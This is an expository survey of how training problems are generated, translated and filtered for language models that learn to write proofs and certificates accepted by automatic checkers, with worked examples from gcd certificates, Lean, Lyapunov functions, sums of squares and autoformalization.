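# Supplying Problems to Models Trained to Produce Checkable Proofs and Certificates

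## What a certificate is and why the model must sometimes succeed

A language model can learn to write proofs and programs with the help of a program that checks its work. The model reads a problem and writes an answer together with a *certificate*, which is extra output that lets a simple program, the *checker*, confirm that the answer is right. A certificate might be a formal proof or an assignment of values that satisfies a logical formula. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if the checker rejects it, and training makes the rewarded outputs more probable. Since nobody has to grade anything by hand, the method can use as many problems as anyone can supply.

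Finding suitable problems is a hard part of training these models. A model has no accepted answers to learn from when it never solves a problem, and it learns almost nothing from a problem it always solves. The useful problems are the ones it sometimes solves, and these change as it improves. Textbooks and competition archives contain a limited number of problems, mostly in ordinary language that a checker cannot read. Researchers have therefore generated problems together with their solutions, translated informal mathematics into formal statements, written easier versions of problems that a model could not solve, and trained models to propose problems themselves.

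### Certificates and checkers

The word "certificate" in this sense comes from work on software reliability. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) argued that a program should return, with each output y for an input x, a witness w (their other word for a certificate), and that a separate checker should then read x, y and w. They wanted to guard against bugs, since a program for a hard task may be too complicated to trust, while its checker is often short enough for a programmer to get right, or even prove correct. One of their examples is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. If they can, the colouring is the certificate. If they can't, a closed loop with an odd number of links can serve as the certificate, because the colours would have to alternate around the loop, which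 is impossible when the number of links is odd. The user can trust this answer without knowing why every network that can't be coloured this way contains such a loop.

The greatest common divisor (gcd) of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both, gives an even smaller example. The gcd of 30 and 21 is 3, and the certificate is the pair of integers −2 and 3. The checker first divides 30 and 21 by 3 and finds no remainder, so 3 is a common divisor. Then it computes

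30·(−2) + 21·3 = −60 + 63 = 3.

The equation 30·(−2) + 21·3 = 3 shows that 30 and 21 have no common divisor larger than 3. Any number that divides both 30 and 21 also divides 30·(−2) and 21·3, so it divides their sum, 3.

No certificate can make this checker accept a wrong answer. The answer 6 fails because 6 does not divide 21. The answer 1 divides both numbers, but 30a + 21b is a multiple of 3 for all integers a and b, so it never equals 1. A right answer can still fail if it comes with a bad certificate. For example, the checker rejects the answer 3 with the pair −2 and 2, which gives −18. One answer may also have several valid certificates. The pair 5 and −7 also works for the answer 3, since 150 − 147 = 3.

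Finding the pair takes more work than checking it. The extended Euclidean algorithm divides repeatedly (30 = 21 + 9, then 21 = 2·9 + 3, then 9 = 3·3), takes the last nonzero remainder as the gcd, and substitutes backwards to get 3 = 21 − 2·9 = 21 − 2·(30 − 21) = 30·(−2) + 21·3. For harder problems the difference is much larger. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) collects competition problems whose solution is an object that a short program can test. One of them asks for a 10-by-10 matrix with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else and rank at most 3 (no more than three of its rows are linearly independent). Finding such a matrix takes an idea, but a program can check it just by testing its size, diagonal, signs and rank.

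### Training a model to satisfy a fixed checker

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small models on this gcd certificate. They used the framework of *interactive proofs* from complexity theory, in which a verifier may send several rounds of queries to a prover before deciding whether to accept. The verifier is a fixed, hand-written algorithm with two guarantees. Completeness means that there is an honest prover whose correct answers the verifier always accepts. Soundness means that, for every input and every prover, however powerful, the verifier accepts an incorrect answer with probability at most s. In the gcd case, s is zero and the interaction is a single message containing the pair of coefficients.

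Both guarantees hold for every input. The model's own merit is only an average, which Amit and colleagues call *verifiability*:

ver(θ) = Pr[the verifier accepts the model's answer and proof],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the probability runs over inputs from some fixed distribution as well as over the model's random choices. A model with verifiability β gives correct answers with probability at least β − s. It may fail often, but a user who runs the verifier will notice the failures.

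In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) train the verifier as a neural network too, instead of keeping it fixed. They hypothesize that proof systems will scale better to real tasks if the verifier can learn the protocol. This makes it possible to include tasks for which nobody can write a formal specification. But soundness then depends on how well the verifier has learned, whereas a two-line argument shows that a hand-written gcd checker is sound.

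Transcript Learning, the first of the two training stages in Amit and colleagues' scheme, trains the model by imitation and needs a stock of transcripts of exchanges that ended in acceptance. For the gcd, the Euclidean algorithm can produce many of these. Given 30 and 21, it yields the sequence 30, 21, 3, −2, 3, and the model learns to continue the first two numbers with the other three. Each update follows the gradient of the probability that the model's output agrees with the accepted transcript. That probability is a lower bound on verifiability, because the model could also succeed with another certificate, such as 5 and −7.

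Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the second stage, does without transcripts. The model receives a problem and writes its own answer and certificate, the training program runs the verifier, and the parameters change only if the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues prove that these updates follow, on average, the gradient of verifiability itself:

∇ver(θ) = E[Acc · ∇ log P(output)],

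where P(output) is the probability that the model gives to what it has just written, and Acc is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 otherwise. The factor Acc is the reason why this stage cannot come first. If the verifier accepts none of the model's outputs, every term is zero and the parameters stay where they are. A rejection carries no hint of how close the attempt came, either, since the verifier gives a single bit at the end. The second stage therefore has to start from a model that already succeeds some of the time, and Transcript Learning is how Amit and colleagues get one.

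Amit and colleagues used a model with 6.3 million parameters and pairs of integers up to 10,000. A baseline that only stated the gcd was right 99.8% of the time. After Transcript Learning, the model was right 98.8% of the time but gave an acceptable certificate for only 60.3% of inputs, so for more than a third of inputs it gave the right answer but could not prove it. Verifier feedback raised the share of inputs with acceptable certificates to 78.3%. The size of that gain is a little unclear because the paper gives the feedback run's starting point as 40% in the text and 48% in a figure caption. The feedback run took four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor, compared with 100,000 iterations for Transcript Learning. Imitating transcripts that also showed the intermediate steps of the Euclidean algorithm worked better than either method, producing acceptable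 certificates for 96.0% of inputs.

When an algorithm can write certificates, imitating them takes far less training than learning from verdicts, at least in this one small case. For most of mathematics we have no such algorithm, so training has to rely much more on verdicts.

### Lean, expert iteration and groups of attempts

For formal mathematics the usual checker is Lean, a proof assistant: a programming language in which a user can state a theorem and write a proof that the software then verifies. A very short example is

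`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The text before `:=` is the statement, that a + b equals b + a for all natural numbers a and b. The text after it is the proof, here a reference to a theorem in Lean's library. Longer proofs usually consist of *tactics*, commands that transform the goal until nothing remains to prove. A small core program, the kernel, checks the finished proof, regardless of who or what wrote it. The statement is the problem and the proof is the certificate. A training system has to fix the statement and let the model write only the proof. It also has to reject `sorry`, a keyword that lets Lean compile an incomplete proof.

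Verifiers for ordinary programs, by contrast, turn a program, its specification and its annotations into logical conditions and pass these to an automatic solver, according to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026). The model writes the code and annotations, and the solver finds the proof. Either kind of tool returns a verdict that can serve as a reward.

The simplest way to learn from such verdicts is *expert iteration*. The model attempts each problem several times and trains on the attempts that the checker accepts, then the improved model repeats the process. This is close to Transcript Learning, except that the model writes the transcripts itself. A problem with no accepted attempt adds no training data in that round.

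Many current reinforcement learning methods compare attempts at the same problem with one another. The best known is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In the form that Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, set out, the model makes K attempts at a problem, and attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, receives the *advantage*

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the K rewards) / (standard deviation of the K rewards + ε),

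where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose K is 8 and the checker accepts one attempt. The mean is 1/8, the accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the seven others get about −0.38 each. With four accepted attempts the values are +1 and −1. If all eight rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the problem contributes no gradient from the comparison, whether the model solved it eight times or not at all.

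The rule of Amit and colleagues has no such subtraction, so unlike GRPO, it keeps changing the parameters even on a problem that the model always solves. Those changes average out to zero because verifiability can't increase any further.

### The signal as a function of the success rate

Let p be the model's success rate on a problem, the share of its independent attempts that the checker accepts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that expert iteration gets at least one accepted attempt is therefore

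1 − (1 − p)^K.

A group comparison also needs at least one failure. All K attempts succeed with probability p^K, and subtracting this case as well leaves the chance of a *mixed* group:

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K.

For K = 8 the two formulas give the following values.

| Success rate p | At least one accepted attempt | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 57.0% |
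| 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 57.0% |
| 0.99 | over 99.9% | 7.7% |

A problem the model solves half the time yields a mixed group about thirteen times as often as one it solves once in a hundred attempts. The mixed-group column is symmetric about p = 0.5, so problems that are too easy waste as much computation as those that are too hard. Expert iteration still collects accepted proofs on easy problems, but mostly of a kind the model already writes reliably.

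More attempts help on hard problems, up to a point. When p is small, both chances are roughly K·p. With 64 attempts instead of 8, the model produces an accepted proof for a problem at p = 0.01 about 47% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance takes 299 attempts. At p = 0.0001, reaching 95% takes about 30,000. At p = 0, no number of attempts is enough, and the model can start learning only with a different problem or some outside help on this one.

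The formulas apply to each problem separately, not to the averages that papers report. Verifiability is the average of p over the problems. A model that always solves half of its problems and never solves the other half has a verifiability of 50%, which looks ideal, but none of its groups will be mixed. Many training systems therefore select problems by the model's current success rate on each.

Even a mixed group may teach less than the table suggests. Plyusov and colleagues point out that a group can contain successes and failures and still miss a rare kind of correct solution. Call the probability of the rare kind τ. Then a group is mixed but contains no instance of it with probability

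(1 − τ)^K − (p − τ)^K − (1 − p)^K.

For p = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, this probability is 45% with 2 attempts, 66% with 8 and 19% with 32. Medium-sized groups, which are common because attempts cost money, can therefore be the worst for variety. They nearly always produce an update, and the update often favours solutions the model was already finding. Plyusov and colleagues reduced the weight of groups with many successes and trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, in groups of 8. The model solved 70.3% of mathematics problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 64.1% under plain GRPO.

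Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more consistent in using those it had. Plyusov and colleagues cite studies on both sides. In some, the trained model does worse than the original once both get enough attempts per problem. In others, long, carefully scaled training extends what a model can solve. The formulas are compatible with either result. They require an accepted attempt on at least one problem, and what the model learns from it may raise p above zero on a related one. Much of the case for supplying easier or related problems rests on that possibility.

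### What a sound checker does not guarantee

A sound checker guarantees that an accepted proof is correct, but not that the problem was faithful, useful or new. This limit applies to every method of supplying problems.

A formal problem is faithful if it means what its author intended. If someone wants the greatest common divisor but writes a specification that requires only a common divisor, the checker will correctly accept 1 for every pair of numbers, and the model will learn to answer 1. Even careful people miss such errors. Balunović and colleagues had a second team member review every problem in their benchmark and tested every checker, but after further verification they still dropped five problems and corrected the checkers of five others. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models with GRPO to write verified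 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and concluded that verifiers help only where the environment supplies clean data and robust specifications. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* adds a separate audit of the model's submissions, and the audit can overrule the verifier.

Whether a problem is useful for training depends on the model as well as the problem. Finding the gcd of 30 and 21 is a good exercise for a model that gets it right half the time, but a waste of eight attempts for a model that always gets it right. The checker accepts the same correct answer from either model.

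A new problem may not need a new certificate. The gcd of 60 and 42 is 6, and the coefficients for 30 and 21 still work: 60·(−2) + 42·3 = 6. A generator could multiply 30 and 21 by every whole number in turn and produce an endless list of distinct problems, all with the certificate −2 and 3. The checker would accept that certificate each time, and a model that had memorized it would only need to scale the gcd.

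## Generating problems together with their certificates

Multiplying 30 and 21 by successive whole numbers gives dull exercises, but each comes with a valid certificate. A generator can guarantee this for much better problems too if it chooses the certificate first and derives the problem from it. It can produce unlimited problems this way without solving any of them. Collecting suitable problems by hand is slower. Balunović and colleagues read about 3,500 problems from the archives of 20 competitions, picked out 158 that suited their benchmark of checkable constructions, and kept 121.

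### Starting from the certificate

Suppose someone writes down two squares and expands their sum:

(x − 2y)² + (x + y)² = (x² − 4xy + 4y²) + (x² + 2xy + y²) = 2x² − 2xy + 5y².

The problem is then to prove that 2x² − 2xy + 5y² is never negative for real x and y. The square of a real number is never negative, so any way of writing the polynomial as a sum of squares is a proof. The checker expands the proposed squares and compares coefficients. Finding the squares is harder, because the expansion has merged their terms. The solver doesn't have to recover the original pair, though, because x² + (x − y)² + (2y)² has the same expansion.

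Factoring works the same way. The generator multiplies two primes, say 101 and 103, and the problem is to write 10,403 as a product of two factors greater than 1. Multiplying two 300-digit primes takes an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to factor such a product on an ordinary computer.

A satisfiability problem consists of *clauses* such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. The generator first picks an assignment, such as a true, b false and c true, then draws random clauses and keeps those the assignment satisfies. It keeps "a or b or not c", because a is true, and discards "not a or b or not c", because all three parts are false. Computer scientists call the result a *planted instance*, because the generator has hidden a solution in it.

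Planting guarantees that a certificate exists, but the model's success rate can still be zero, as it would be for factoring the product of two 300-digit primes. Every planted problem also has a solution, so the model is never given a polynomial that is negative somewhere or an unsatisfiable set of clauses.

### Lyapunov functions built backwards

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, applied this idea to a problem that has no general method of solution. A *dynamical system* is a set of equations for how some quantities change over time. An equilibrium of the system is stable if every state that starts close enough to it stays close. Aleksandr Lyapunov proved in 1892 that a certain kind of function, now named after him, certifies stability. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else and unbounded far away, and it never increases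 as the system evolves. If f gives the direction and speed of change in each state, the last condition is

∇V · f ≤ 0,

where ∇V, the gradient, points in the direction in which V rises fastest.

Even experts can fail to find a V for a given f, but it is easy to find an f for a given V, because any movement that never increases V will do. Alfarano and colleagues picked a random V and took −∇V, the direction in which V decreases fastest. They multiplied each of its coordinates by a random function that is never negative, then added random movement at right angles to ∇V, which leaves V unchanged. Finally, they simplified the equations for f to hide how they had made them.

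Take V = x² + y², whose gradient is (2x, 2y). Multiplying the coordinates of −∇V by 1 and y² gives (−2x, −2y³). The vector (−y, x) is at right angles to the gradient, and x times that vector is (−xy, x²). Adding the two parts gives the system

dx/dt = −2x − xy, dy/dt = x² − 2y³.

Along this system V changes at the rate 2x(−2x − xy) + 2y(x² − 2y³) = −4x² − 4y⁴, which is never positive. The terms from the sideways movement cancel here but remain in the equations, so a solver has to find V despite them.

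Alfarano and colleagues avoided two simpler designs that would have made V too easy to find. If f were just −∇V, the model would only have to integrate f to recover V. And if the sideways vectors all had length 1, factors of 1/‖∇V‖ would remain in the equations, and the model could learn to recognize them. They generated a million polynomial systems with two to five equations and a million non-polynomial ones, with five systems for each V, and trained transformers to produce V from the system. On new polynomial systems from the same generator, the model's first guess was right 99% of the time.

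### Sums of squares from matrices

The sum-of-squares example has grown into a small research area. In *Learning to Coordinate Symbolic Tools*, Chen, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated problems almost exactly as described above. They sampled between one and five polynomials in up to three variables, gave each square a whole-number weight from 1 to 10, and showed the model a scrambled expansion of the sum.

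Zuo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Conjectures to Lean Formalizations*, start from a matrix instead of squaring random polynomials, because expanding the squares often gives huge or badly unbalanced coefficients. The polynomial 2x² − 2xy + 5y² corresponds to the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 5). The diagonal holds the coefficients of x² and y², and the two entries of −1 add up to the coefficient of xy. Polynomials of higher degree have such matrices too, with products like x²y in place of x and y. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when one of its matrices is *positive semidefinite*, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues.

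Such matrices are easy to make. One method is to make every diagonal entry at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The matrix above meets this condition, since 2 and 5 are both at least 1, and its entries directly give the sum of squares (x − y)² + x² + 4y². Another method starts with a random polynomial with whole-number coefficients and adds a large enough multiple of some squares to make the result a sum of squares. Zuo and colleagues used several such methods to produce over a million polynomials in 3 to 10 variables, along with their certificates.

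A conventional solver can search for a way to write a polynomial as a sum of squares, but it slows down quickly as the list of *monomials* (products such as x²y) that the squares may contain gets longer. Finding a nearly shortest list for a given polynomial is hard, so Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Sum-of-Squares*, chose a short list first, filled in a random positive semidefinite matrix, and expanded the result into a polynomial. They trained transformers on over 100 million such polynomials to predict the list, and left the rest of the certificate to the solver. If the predicted list was too short, their program lengthened it and tried again. On one set of sparse polynomials with six variables and degree 20, the average time fell from about 1,606 seconds to 7.4.

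### Deducing forward and tracing back

AlphaGeometry, a system for olympiad geometry that Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University published in 2024, starts from a random diagram instead of a finished certificate. A rule-based engine derives every fact it can about the diagram and records which earlier facts each step used. The generator then picks a derived fact as the theorem, traces the records back to the premises it depended on, and keeps only those premises as the problem and the steps that connect them to the theorem as the proof.

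Tracing back also identifies objects that are needed in the proof but don't appear in the theorem. Suppose the diagram contains a triangle ABC with AB = AC, and the midpoint D of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD have equal sides, so the angles at B and C are equal. Since D isn't part of the theorem about the angles, the generator can leave it out of the problem and make "add the midpoint of BC" the first step of the proof. Such a step is called an auxiliary construction. The engine can't produce one by itself, so AlphaGeometry uses its language model to propose them. Trinh and colleagues generated about 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs contained an auxiliary construction.

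### Setting the difficulty

The obvious way to control difficulty is by size, such as the number of variables, the degree, the number of squares or the number of digits, but large problems can still be easy. For example, 10,403 is 102² − 1, so it factors as (102 − 1)(102 + 1), and the same method quickly factors the product of two enormous primes if they are close enough together. A satisfiability problem with many variables and few clauses is also easy, because a large share of all assignments satisfy it.

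Pelleriti and colleagues varied the number of variables, the degree, the length of the monomial list and the pattern of the matrix. The pattern greatly affected how often their transformer predicted a sufficient list. Before any repair, the transformer succeeded on 85–95% of polynomials whose matrices were sparse or split into separate blocks, but its failure rate reached 100% on the hardest dense and low-rank ones. The number of variables made little difference except in the dense case.

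A designer can't always foresee such effects. One alternative is to base the difficulty on the model's own success rate. Zuo and colleagues did a simple version of this by hand, gathering the training problems that the model still failed after a first stage of training and presenting them from easy to hard. On their benchmark, the ordering raised the share of collected problems solved only from 42.16% to 43.14%, which is one more problem out of 102.

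### Showing the certificate or only the problem

A generator produces both the problem and its certificate, so the trainer can either show the model the certificate to imitate or hold it back and reward any certificate the checker accepts. Imitation works even when the model's success rate is zero. But if a model answered the opening example with x² + (x − y)² + (2y)², imitation would push it towards the hidden (x − 2y)² + (x + y)², even though its own answer is equally valid. Chen and colleagues give this problem as their reason for following imitation with GRPO.

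At that stage, Chen and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues both used a finer-grained reward than 1 or 0. Chen and colleagues gave −1 for a missing answer and otherwise a score that depended mostly on algebraic correctness. Zuo and colleagues rewarded the model for coming close to the polynomial, because a later program in their system corrects small errors in the coefficients and passes the exact result to Lean.

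Chen and colleagues report large gains, but these are hard to attribute. Their starting model solved 7.63% of sum-of-squares problems, and 51.82% after imitation training. After further training with GRPO, and with access to algebra software, it solved 78.96%. The software alone raised the starting model's score to 44.73%, and they didn't test the GRPO model without it, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 51.82% to 78.96% came from the reward.

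Zuo and colleagues did compare the stages. Their benchmark has 102 problems collected from competitions and other published sources and 420 generated ones.

| Training | Collected problems solved | Generated problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 34.31% | 14.76% |
| Imitation only | 40.20% | 21.19% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 43.14% | 25.95% |

Imitation alone did better than reinforcement learning alone, and the two together did best. But on the collected problems, the percentages represent 35, 41 and 44 solved problems, so the differences are small and could partly be luck.

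### Why generated problems may differ from natural ones

A model trained on backward-generated problems may become good at those problems but still do badly on problems from other sources. For example, a generator can produce polynomial inequalities by expanding sums of squares, but people who want an inequality proved rarely got it that way.

One reason to expect this is that choosing certificates evenly doesn't choose problems evenly. The probability that a problem appears is the sum of the probabilities of all the certificates that lead to it:

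P(problem) = Σ P(certificate), over every certificate that generates the problem.

Problems with many certificates therefore turn up more often, and these may well be easier. Alfarano and colleagues cite Yehuda and colleagues (2020), who observed that backward generation for hard problems sometimes concentrates on easier sub-problems.

Planted problems can also carry traces of their solutions. In satisfiability with three variables per clause, there are eight ways to negate some, all or none of the three, and the hidden assignment rules out exactly one of them. Across the remaining seven, each variable appears four times in the form that the assignment makes true and three times in the opposite form. With enough clauses, a solver can recover the hidden assignment by counting which form of each variable is more common. Clauses drawn without a hidden assignment lack this imbalance, so a model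 that had learned to count would have learned nothing useful about them. The generator can restore the balance by also dropping clauses in which all three parts are true, but then the exact opposite of the hidden assignment also satisfies every clause.

### Results on problems from other sources

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on problems from their own generator. Pelleriti and colleagues changed the distribution between training and testing. For example, a model trained on polynomials of degree 12 still did fairly well on degree 20. But these polynomials were synthetic too, and Pelleriti and colleagues name the lack of real-world benchmarks as a limitation.

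Alfarano and colleagues also generated random polynomial systems without starting from a Lyapunov function, and kept those for which a conventional solver could find a certificate. The model trained on backward-built polynomial systems found Lyapunov functions for 73% of one such set, compared with nearly 100% on backward-built systems. On another set, where the solver had looked for *barrier functions* (a weaker certificate that may be zero away from the equilibrium), the model succeeded on 35%. They argue that a model that had only learned to invert the generator would have scored close to zero on both sets. That seems right, though the drop from nearly 100% is still considerable.

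Adding a few hundred examples closed much of the gap. When Alfarano and colleagues mixed 300 solved barrier problems into the million backward-built ones, accuracy rose from 35% to 89% on barrier problems and from 73% to 83% on the Lyapunov set. Even 30 examples brought the barrier score to 61%. The kind of example mattered more than the number, since 10,000 solved Lyapunov problems raised the barrier score only to 38%. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from showing the model what sort of function the barrier problems required.

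They also tested the model on random systems that no solver had screened for a certificate, after removing only the plainly unstable ones. It found Lyapunov functions for about 10–12% of the polynomial systems. The best possible score is unknown because nobody knows how many of these systems are stable. Training further on 1,000 of the model's own verified solutions raised its score from 11.7% to 13.5% on systems with two or three equations. Training on 5,000 brought no further gain and lowered accuracy on the solver-made Lyapunov set from 84% to 72%.

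Nobody had wanted to analyse any of these systems. In *SLyM*, Fu, Li and You (2026) ran that test on 109 systems from published work on control engineering. The transformer of Alfarano and colleagues solved 41 of them (38%), while SOSTOOLS, a conventional sum-of-squares package, solved 68. Every method did better on the published systems than on generated ones, so the ranking is more informative than the score. The transformer came third of seven methods on 600 generated systems, solving 24%, but last on the published ones. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to it, since Fu and colleagues asked for functions valid in a bounded region and the transformer had been trained to find functions valid everywhere. Even so, a fall from third place to last is what we would expect if the objection is right.

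Fu and colleagues' own method came first, with 92 of the 109, and it was also trained partly on backward-built systems. Its language model proposes only which terms V should contain, and an optimization program computes the coefficients. They added 820 pairs to the 30,000 in the training set and repeated each of the 820 ten times. These pairs came from new systems that the model had failed to solve and a search program had then solved. As with the 300 barrier examples, the system came before the certificate. But the method also runs the search program at test time whenever the model's proposals fail, so we can't tell from its score how much the added pairs contributed.

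For inequalities, the best evidence is the comparison by Zuo and colleagues. Adding the imitation stage, which uses generated certificates, to reinforcement learning helped on problems that people had written, but much less than on generated ones. The model solved 47 more of the 420 generated problems, an increase of about three quarters, and 9 more of the 102 collected from people, an increase of about a quarter.

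AlphaGeometry is the most successful case of transfer. Its language model was trained on no human proofs, yet the full system solved 25 of 30 problems adapted from the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. As in Fu and colleagues' method, the model supplies only part of the certificate and a conventional program produces the rest. The conventional program works equally well on problems from any source, which may be why both systems did better on natural problems than a transformer that had to write the entire function itself. None of these experiments separates that effect from the effect of the generated problems' quality.

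## Translating informal mathematics into formal statements

Using problems written by people avoids the question of whether generated problems resemble natural ones. NuminaMath, a public collection, has 860,000 competition problems with solutions. But these problems are in ordinary language, and translating them by hand is slow. Sivakumar, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *Conjecturing*, cite a report that experts can take over eight hours to write a single International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problem in a formal language.

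In *autoformalization*, a language model called the *formalizer* translates an informal problem into a formal statement, without a proof. The translated problem may have no solution, because the original or the translation may be wrong, whereas a problem built backwards from its certificate always has one. Most of the pipeline therefore consists of filters.

### How a true problem becomes false or trivial

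Suppose a textbook asks for a proof that n² − 6n + 9 = (n − 3)² for every natural number n. A word-for-word translation into Lean is

`theorem square (n : Nat) : n^2 - 6*n + 9 = (n - 3)^2`

This statement is well-formed in Lean but false. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 1 − 6 and 1 − 3 are both 0. For n = 1, the left side is therefore 0 + 9 = 9 and the right side is 0² = 0, whereas ordinary arithmetic gives 4 on both sides. The Lean statement fails for every n from 0 to 5 and holds from 6 onwards, because n² is then at least 6n.

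Adding the assumption `(h : 6 ≤ n)` would make the statement true but exclude six cases that the textbook included. Declaring n an integer, with `(n : Int)`, keeps all the cases, because subtraction on integers can go below zero.

The same rule can also make a problem trivial. If the textbook asks for a proof that n² − 6n + 9 is never negative, the natural-number translation has a one-line proof:

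`theorem nonneg (n : Nat) : 0 ≤ n^2 - 6*n + 9 := Nat.zero_le _`

The proof relies on the fact that no natural number is below zero. It would work for any other natural-number expression in the same place, so a model can prove the theorem without using the perfect square.

### Collecting, translating and compiling

The first step is to collect informal problems, and the text people post is often incomplete. Lean Workbook, a corpus of translated problems that Ying and colleagues released in 2024, draws mainly on an online forum for competition mathematics. One of its problems is to prove that f(f(x) + 1) = f(x) + 1 for all real x, with no condition on f. The line probably comes from the middle of a longer solution. Even a perfect translation of it is false, because the equation fails when f is always 0.

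Many problems also ask for an answer, which the formalizer must supply because a theorem has to state it. If the problem is to solve x² − 4x = 0, a formalizer that guesses 0 could state that 0 is a solution, which is provable but omits 4. Stating the set of all solutions is safer, because the theorem is then true only if that set is {0, 4}. Lean Workbook contains a mistake of this kind. The original problem asks for the solutions of the three equations x³ + y + z = 1, x + y³ + z = 1 and x + y + z³ = 1, and the translation states that x, y and z must be equal, which is false because (1, 0, 0) is a solution.

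Sivakumar and colleagues measured how much harder translation becomes when the formalizer has to find the answer itself. They adapted 457 problems from two existing benchmarks and had a language model judge whether each translation included the right answer in the right place. GPT-4.1 passed on 78.8% of problems when it received the answer along with the problem, and on 26.7% when it did not. Collections such as NuminaMath avoid much of this difficulty because the formalizer can take the answer from the solution.

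The formalizer then translates each problem several times, because any single translation is quite likely to be wrong. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, the best accuracy Sivakumar and colleagues cited in 2025 was 31.28%. Making ten translations per problem instead of one raised the share of problems for which GPT-4.1 produced at least one correct translation from 26.7% to 61.3%. The share would have exceeded 95% if all the problems had been equally hard for the model and the translations had been independent, so the formalizer evidently gets some problems wrong nearly every time. Later steps also have to separate the correct translations from the incorrect ones.

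Compiling removes the translations that aren't valid Lean. It catches misspelled names, missing brackets and mismatched types, such as a number added to a set. But both theorems about n² − 6n + 9 compile. So does a Lean Workbook statement that contains `xy` where the original meant x times y. Lean treats `xy` as another variable, which changes the inequality.

### Judging faithfulness

If a problem already has a trusted formal version, a program can try to prove that a new translation is equivalent to it. Sivakumar and colleagues do this with a fixed set of Lean tactics. The method seldom accepts a wrong translation, but it rejects some correct ones because the tactics can't prove that two differently written statements are equivalent. It is useful for measuring formalizers on a benchmark, but not for building a corpus from new problems, which have no trusted version.

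For new problems, a language model usually checks the translation against the original. Another model may first translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language, so that the first model compares two informal texts. This catches changed conclusions and dropped conditions, but the back-translation can hide an error by restoring the intended meaning. A model would most naturally translate the false theorem above as "n² − 6n + 9 equals (n − 3)² for every natural number n", which matches the textbook exactly.

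A more careful review is possible when there are only a few statements. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, built a system of language-model agents that formalizes the main results of research papers. They argue that a model is overconfident when it evaluates its own work, so a separate agent reviews the target theorems before large-scale proving begins. The reviewer compares the original human statement of each theorem, a prose version stored beside the code, and the Lean statement, checking that the hypotheses, quantifiers, definitions and conclusion match. It can report a mismatch but can't edit anything, so another agent makes the repairs, and the review repeats until the targets pass. The system formalized and proved all seven target theorems from two papers, along with the lemmas they needed, 258 results in total. Repeated review is practical for seven targets, but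 a corpus of a million training problems would need a check that uses much less compute per statement.

Even a perfect judge of faithfulness would approve an accurate translation of a false problem, so finding these errors requires testing the statement itself.

### Testing for contradictions and false statements

A statement is *vacuous* if it is provable only because its assumptions contradict each other. For example, an exercise might say "Twice a number is 7. Show that four times the number is 14." If the formalizer makes the number a natural number x, the assumption becomes 2x = 7, which no natural number satisfies. Lean can derive anything from a contradiction, so the model could also "prove" that four times the number is 15.

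To test for contradictory assumptions, the prover drops the conclusion and tries to derive `False`, Lean's name for a proposition that has no proof, from the assumptions alone. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. If it fails, there may still be a contradiction that is hard to find. An example that satisfies all the assumptions would show that they are consistent, but finding one can also be hard. Neither check detects a statement like the trivial inequality above, which has no contradictory assumptions.

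The prover can also try to prove the negation. The negation of "the equation holds for all n" is "the equation fails for some n", so the single counterexample n = 1 disproves the false theorem above. The program has to negate the whole statement, including the "for all". If it negated only the equation, the prover would have to show that the equation fails for every n, which is also false because the equation holds from n = 6 onwards.

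Proving the negation of a formal statement shows conclusively that the statement is false, whether the mistake was in the original or in the translation. But a false statement passes this test if the prover can't find a counterexample or can't verify it. A vacuous statement always passes, because disproving it would require an example that meets its assumptions, and none exists. A pipeline therefore also needs to test for contradictory assumptions. Neither test detects an unfaithful translation that is true and not vacuous.

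AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, looks for disproofs as part of its training. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on millions of machine-translated problems, and Google DeepMind (2024) says it searches in Lean for either a proof or a disproof. The 2025 paper lists a "disprove rate" of 50% among the training settings, which presumably means that half of the attempts are to prove the negation. AlphaProof stops attempting a statement once it has disproved it. Repeating the test during training has an advantage over filtering once at the start, because a stronger prover can disprove statements that an earlier version could not.

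### Removing duplicates

Since the formalizer translates each problem several times, it produces many near-copies. A program can easily remove exact duplicates, but two translations of the same problem usually differ in variable names or in the order of the assumptions. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) kept one formal statement for each informal statement in Lean Workbook, which reduced about 140,000 pairs to 89,221 statements.

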